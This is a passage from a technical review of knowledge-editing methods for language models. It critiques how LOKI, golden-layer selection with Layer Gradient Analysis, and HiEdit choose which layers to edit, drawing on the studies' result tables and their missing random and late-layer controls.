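where the activations are those of the layer's neurons, the final output is what the last layer's MLP produces, and the input is the token vectors before the first layer. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures how strongly two sets of vectors depend on each other, and λ₁ and λ₂ are adjustable weights. The idea is that a layer with a high score has kept what matters for the output and discarded the rest of the input. LOKI edits the layers with the highest scores, three of them in its main experiment.

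HSIC compares patterns of similarity:

1. Run m texts through the model and record both vectors for each text.
2. Make a table K of the similarities between all pairs of texts according to the first vector, and a table L of those according to the second.
3. Centre each table, so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other, add up the products and divide by (m − 1)².

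Suppose a layer gives texts 1 and 2 identical activations, and gives texts 3 and 4 identical activations that are completely different from those of the first pair. If similarity is 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs, the entries of the centred table are 0.5 within a pair and −0.5 between pairs. If the final output groups the texts in the same way, all 16 products are 0.25, and HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the output instead groups text 1 with text 3 and text 2 with text 4, half the products are −0.25 and cancel the rest, so HSIC is zero. HSIC is also zero if the layer gives all four texts the same activations, because centring then makes every entry of K zero.

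That last case shows a problem with using HSIC to find the layer relevant to one fact. LOKI makes its texts by putting different passages, usually five, in front of the same edit prompt. It averages each text's vectors over the tokens, so the criterion has only about five samples. These samples differ only in the added passages. Centring removes whatever the samples share, so the score mostly reflects how the layer passes on differences between unrelated passages. The fact about the Space Needle could affect the score only through its interaction with those passages.

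The rule also favours late layers by construction, because a layer near the end has fewer steps between it and the final output, and more between it and the input. In the last layer, the output is just the activations multiplied by a matrix. We therefore expect late layers to score highly for almost any text. In 1,000 edits of Llama-3-8B with zsRE questions, LOKI mostly chose late layers and sometimes layers just past the middle, whereas causal tracing usually identifies early or middle layers.

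The two weights make the score harder to interpret. They are equal in the zsRE experiment. In an experiment on correcting false statements, λ₂ is nearly nine times λ₁ for Llama-3-8B. In another on recent events with GPT-J, λ₁ is about 21 times λ₂. Eskandar and colleagues chose these values by searching for settings that gave good results, and the weights also control a term in the training of each edit. The rule can therefore change between tasks from mainly following the output to mainly avoiding the input.

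### The missing control in LOKI's ablation

LOKI changes the selected layers by gradient descent, but first projects each change onto the null space of the output matrix (the activation directions that the matrix maps to zero). This is meant to limit damage to existing knowledge without collecting text that expresses it. Eskandar and colleagues tested the layer rule with and without this projection, using 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. The last row of the table comes from a separate comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

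| Layers edited | Null-space projection | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 4 to 8 | No | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Selected | No | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Fixed, 4 to 8 | Yes | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Selected | Yes | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Fixed, 21 (fine-tuning) | No | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

With projection, selecting the layers raises the average from 0.76 to 0.88. Most of the gain comes from generalization, which rises by 0.24, while locality barely changes. The gain is large, but it compares three mostly late layers with five early ones. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes random layers or a fixed set of late layers, so the improvement could come entirely from editing later in the network, or partly from editing fewer layers.

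The fine-tuning result gives some evidence for this worry. Without projection, always editing layer 21 gave almost the same reliability and generalization as editing the layers LOKI selected. It did much more damage to unrelated answers, but that might be because it used five times the learning rate and twice as many training steps, without LOKI's limit on the size of each change. A fair control would apply LOKI's training to layer 21, or to the three layers LOKI chooses most often.

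A second test, in the appendix, combines LOKI's layer rule with AlphaEdit's way of changing weights. After 1,000 edits, the average score rose from 0.76 with the fixed early layers to 0.84 with the selected ones, but after 1, 10 or 100 edits the two versions were within 0.01 of each other. If the rule were finding the layers that store each fact, it should help from the first edit. A benefit that appears only after hundreds of edits suggests that the selected layers degrade less as edits accumulate. Choosing different layers for different facts also spreads the edits over more matrices, as random selection would.

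After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit itself scored 0.88 on paraphrases but only 0.76 on the edited prompts, which is a bit odd. The combination would also be less convenient than AlphaEdit alone, because AlphaEdit needs statistics from ordinary text for every layer it might edit, and collecting them for all 32 layers takes about 56 hours on one A100 graphics card.

### One fixed layer for every fact

MOSE and LOKI both assume that different facts need different layers. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much choosing a layer for each fact could improve edits. They edited every fact in a dataset at every layer, one fact at a time, using R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average, which they call a golden layer. The score is the share of the new answer's tokens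 that the edited model predicts correctly. Each cell in the table gives the score for the best layer per fact, followed by the score for the best fixed layer.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 1.000, 0.999 | 0.969, 0.967 | 1.000, 0.976 |
| WikiBio | 0.890, 0.826 | 1.000, 0.991 | 0.930, 0.854 |
| WikiRecent | 0.997, 0.989 | 0.990, 0.979 | 0.999, 0.979 |
| CounterFact | 1.000, 0.987 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |

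In most cases, editing one fixed layer works nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps are on WikiBio, where the new answer is a whole sentence of biography. Even there, the fixed layer scores higher than the layer chosen by causal tracing: 0.826 against 0.689 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.854 against 0.682 in Gemma3-12B.

The first number in each cell is also higher than any practical rule could achieve, because it is the best of 32 or 48 results, chosen after seeing all of them. So for single edits, choosing a layer for each fact can add at most 0.06 to 0.08 on WikiBio and almost nothing on CounterFact. This fits LOKI's results, where selection made no real difference until the edits had accumulated.

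An estimate of the golden layer doesn't have to be exact. In GPT-2 XL, the WikiBio score rises gradually from 0.748 at layer 12 to 0.781 at layer 15, 0.819 at layer 17 and 0.826 at layer 19. Datta and colleagues could therefore choose a good layer using only a tenth of each dataset, or a different dataset. This lowered the score by less than 0.02 on average. They conclude that golden layers depend much more on the model than on the data.

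However, a golden layer for one score may be a poor layer for another. These are the best fixed layers for zsRE under different measures:

| Measure | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | LLaMA2-7B (32 layers) | Gemma3-12B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited question | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| New answer to a paraphrase | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Questions that follow from the new fact | 29 | 12 | 22 |
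| Average of all measures | 16 | 7 | 19 |

In GPT-2 XL, editing the last layer is best for keeping unrelated answers unchanged on all five datasets in the study, probably because ROME edits hardly work there and so change very little. In Gemma3-12B, the best layer for the edited question is 22 layers away from the best layer for its paraphrase, though both questions are about the same fact. If the best layer to edit (the "golden layer") were where the model stored the fact, it shouldn't change when the question is reworded.

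### Layer Gradient Analysis

Editing at every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also propose a faster way to find a golden layer, called Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). For each question in a small sample, it computes two gradients of the model's loss with respect to a layer's weights. One is for the question followed by the old answer (g), and the other is for the question followed by the new answer (g′). The layer's score is the sum over the sample of

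g · g′

LGA discards layers whose scores are extreme outliers, then picks the layer with the highest remaining score. On GPT-2 XL, this was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Unlike LOKI's rule, it requires both answers, but it picks one layer for the whole dataset.

The justification is that a high score means a small edit will be enough. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the loss on the new answer by δ has length δ/‖g′‖. The dot product g · g′ is at most ‖g‖ × ‖g′‖, so a high score guarantees a large g′ unless g is very large. For example, if δ is 1, ‖g‖ is 2 and the dot product is 10, then ‖g′‖ is at least 5, and a change of length 0.2 or less is enough.

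By this argument, one could use the length of g′ and ignore the old answer. Datta and colleagues tried that on WikiBio and report that the full method does much better, but the difference comes only from GPT-2 XL. Its score on the edited prompts rose from 0.406 to 0.748 when they included the old answer, while the two versions gave identical results in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The 0.748 matches the score of layer 12 to four decimal places, so LGA probably chose that layer. Layer 12 recovers less than half of the gap between the traced layer and the best fixed one.

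This study includes random layers, unlike the tests of MOSE and LOKI. The next table gives scores on zsRE, first for the edited question and then for a paraphrase.

| Model | Three random layers (average) | Causal tracing | LGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.854, 0.592 | 0.967, 0.747 | 0.985, 0.815 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.958, 0.812 | 0.959, 0.886 | 0.963, 0.899 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.820, 0.769 | 0.858, 0.704 | 0.954, 0.880 |

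In LLaMA2-7B, the choice of layer makes almost no difference to the edited question and a moderate one to the paraphrase. In the other two models, LGA is clearly better than random choice. However, the random baseline averages only three layers, so a single layer close to the output, where edits hardly work, would lower it a lot. Part of LGA's advantage may come from avoiding such layers, which a simple rule against editing the last layers would also do.

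The ranking can also change when edits accumulate. After ten consecutive edits on zsRE, LGA's layer still did much better than the traced layer in GPT-2 XL (0.827 against 0.508), but the order reversed in Gemma3-12B (0.489 for LGA and 0.650 for tracing). Ten edits are a small sample, though this is another sign that the best layer for one edit may not be the best for many.

### Learned selection in HiEdit

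A rule for choosing layers can also be learned. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on editors that use a hypernetwork, a small network trained to turn ordinary fine-tuning gradients into better weight changes. It adds a second network that uses the gradients for each fact to select which weight matrices to change. During training, this second network receives a reward when changing only the selected matrices works better than changing all of them.

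For zsRE questions in Llama-3-8B, HiEdit picks 6 matrices from only 12 candidates, the MLP input matrices in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. Wang and colleagues took this range from earlier work, where it had given good results. HiEdit's results can therefore show whether it helps to choose among these layers, but not whether they are better than the others.

They compared HiEdit with random selection after 8,000 successive edits. Their comparison seems to mix two kinds of hypernetwork, because the text describes one kind but the HiEdit scores match those of another. The table below uses the scores, in percent, for the kind the text describes. Retention is the average success on the first 500 edited facts, across both the original questions and paraphrases.

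| Matrices changed | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 27.0 | 63.4 |
| 6 at random | 80.1 | 78.3 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| 6 with the largest gradients | 74.6 | 72.8 | 23.3 | 58.9 |
| 6 chosen by HiEdit | 83.6 | 81.9 | 41.8 | 73.7 |

HiEdit scores about 3.5 percentage points higher than random selection on the edited questions and about 8 points higher on unrelated ones. This is the best evidence in the four studies that choosing a location for each fact helps, because the random baseline changes the same number of matrices in the same range. Changing fewer matrices also helps in itself. On unrelated questions, random selection achieves almost half of HiEdit's improvement over changing all 12.

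Choosing the matrices with the largest gradients did worse on every measure than choosing at random. When a matrix has a large gradient, a small change to it greatly affects the new answer, but may also greatly affect other answers.

The score for unrelated questions must measure correct answers rather than agreement with the original model, because the unedited model scores only 38.6 and would score 100 on agreement. HiEdit scores higher, at 41.8. Thousands of edits in the same question format probably taught the model something about how to answer such questions, which would raise the score without protecting any particular fact.

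HiEdit chooses different layers for different questions, although it selects layer 13 for more than 88% of them. Questions about music tend to use layers 20 and 24, and questions about diseases use layers 14 and 15. This is weak evidence that the model stores music and medicine in different layers, because the analysis of topics covers only 32 questions and the published examples have very similar wording within each topic. The music questions ask for a singer's type of voice, and the disease questions ask for a cause of death. The network that selects layers takes gradients as input, so it could be responding to the type of question or answer. Comparing music questions about birthplaces with disease questions about birthplaces would help to separate topic from wording.

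### Editability without storage

Suppose that a rule did beat random and fixed layers in a fair test. This would show that the selected layers are good places for a particular kind of edit, but the edit might still leave the old fact where it was. LOKI's projection makes this explicit. It requires each weight change Δ to respond only to activation directions that the matrix W currently ignores. If h₀ is the part of an activation vector h in those directions, the edited matrix gives

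(W + Δ)h = Wh + Δh₀

The old output Wh is still there in full, and the edit adds something on top of it.

The old answer can therefore come back when a reworded question activates those directions less, as it can after unlearning in the wrong weights. Even if LOKI had found the exact matrix that stores the fact, its edit would have left the fact there. This is acceptable for updating an answer, but it would be a serious problem for someone trying to delete a private address.

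Single edits to Llama-3-8B also succeeded at very different depths. In the comparison by Eskandar and colleagues, ROME at layer 5, MEMIT at layers 4 to 8, fine-tuning at layer 21 and LOKI at its selected layers all scored at least 0.99 on the edited zsRE questions. After 1,000 edits, MEMIT scored 0, ROME 0.03, fine-tuning 0.83 and LOKI 0.91. All four methods started from the same model, with its facts in the same places, so these differences reflect how well each method works on a model it has already edited.
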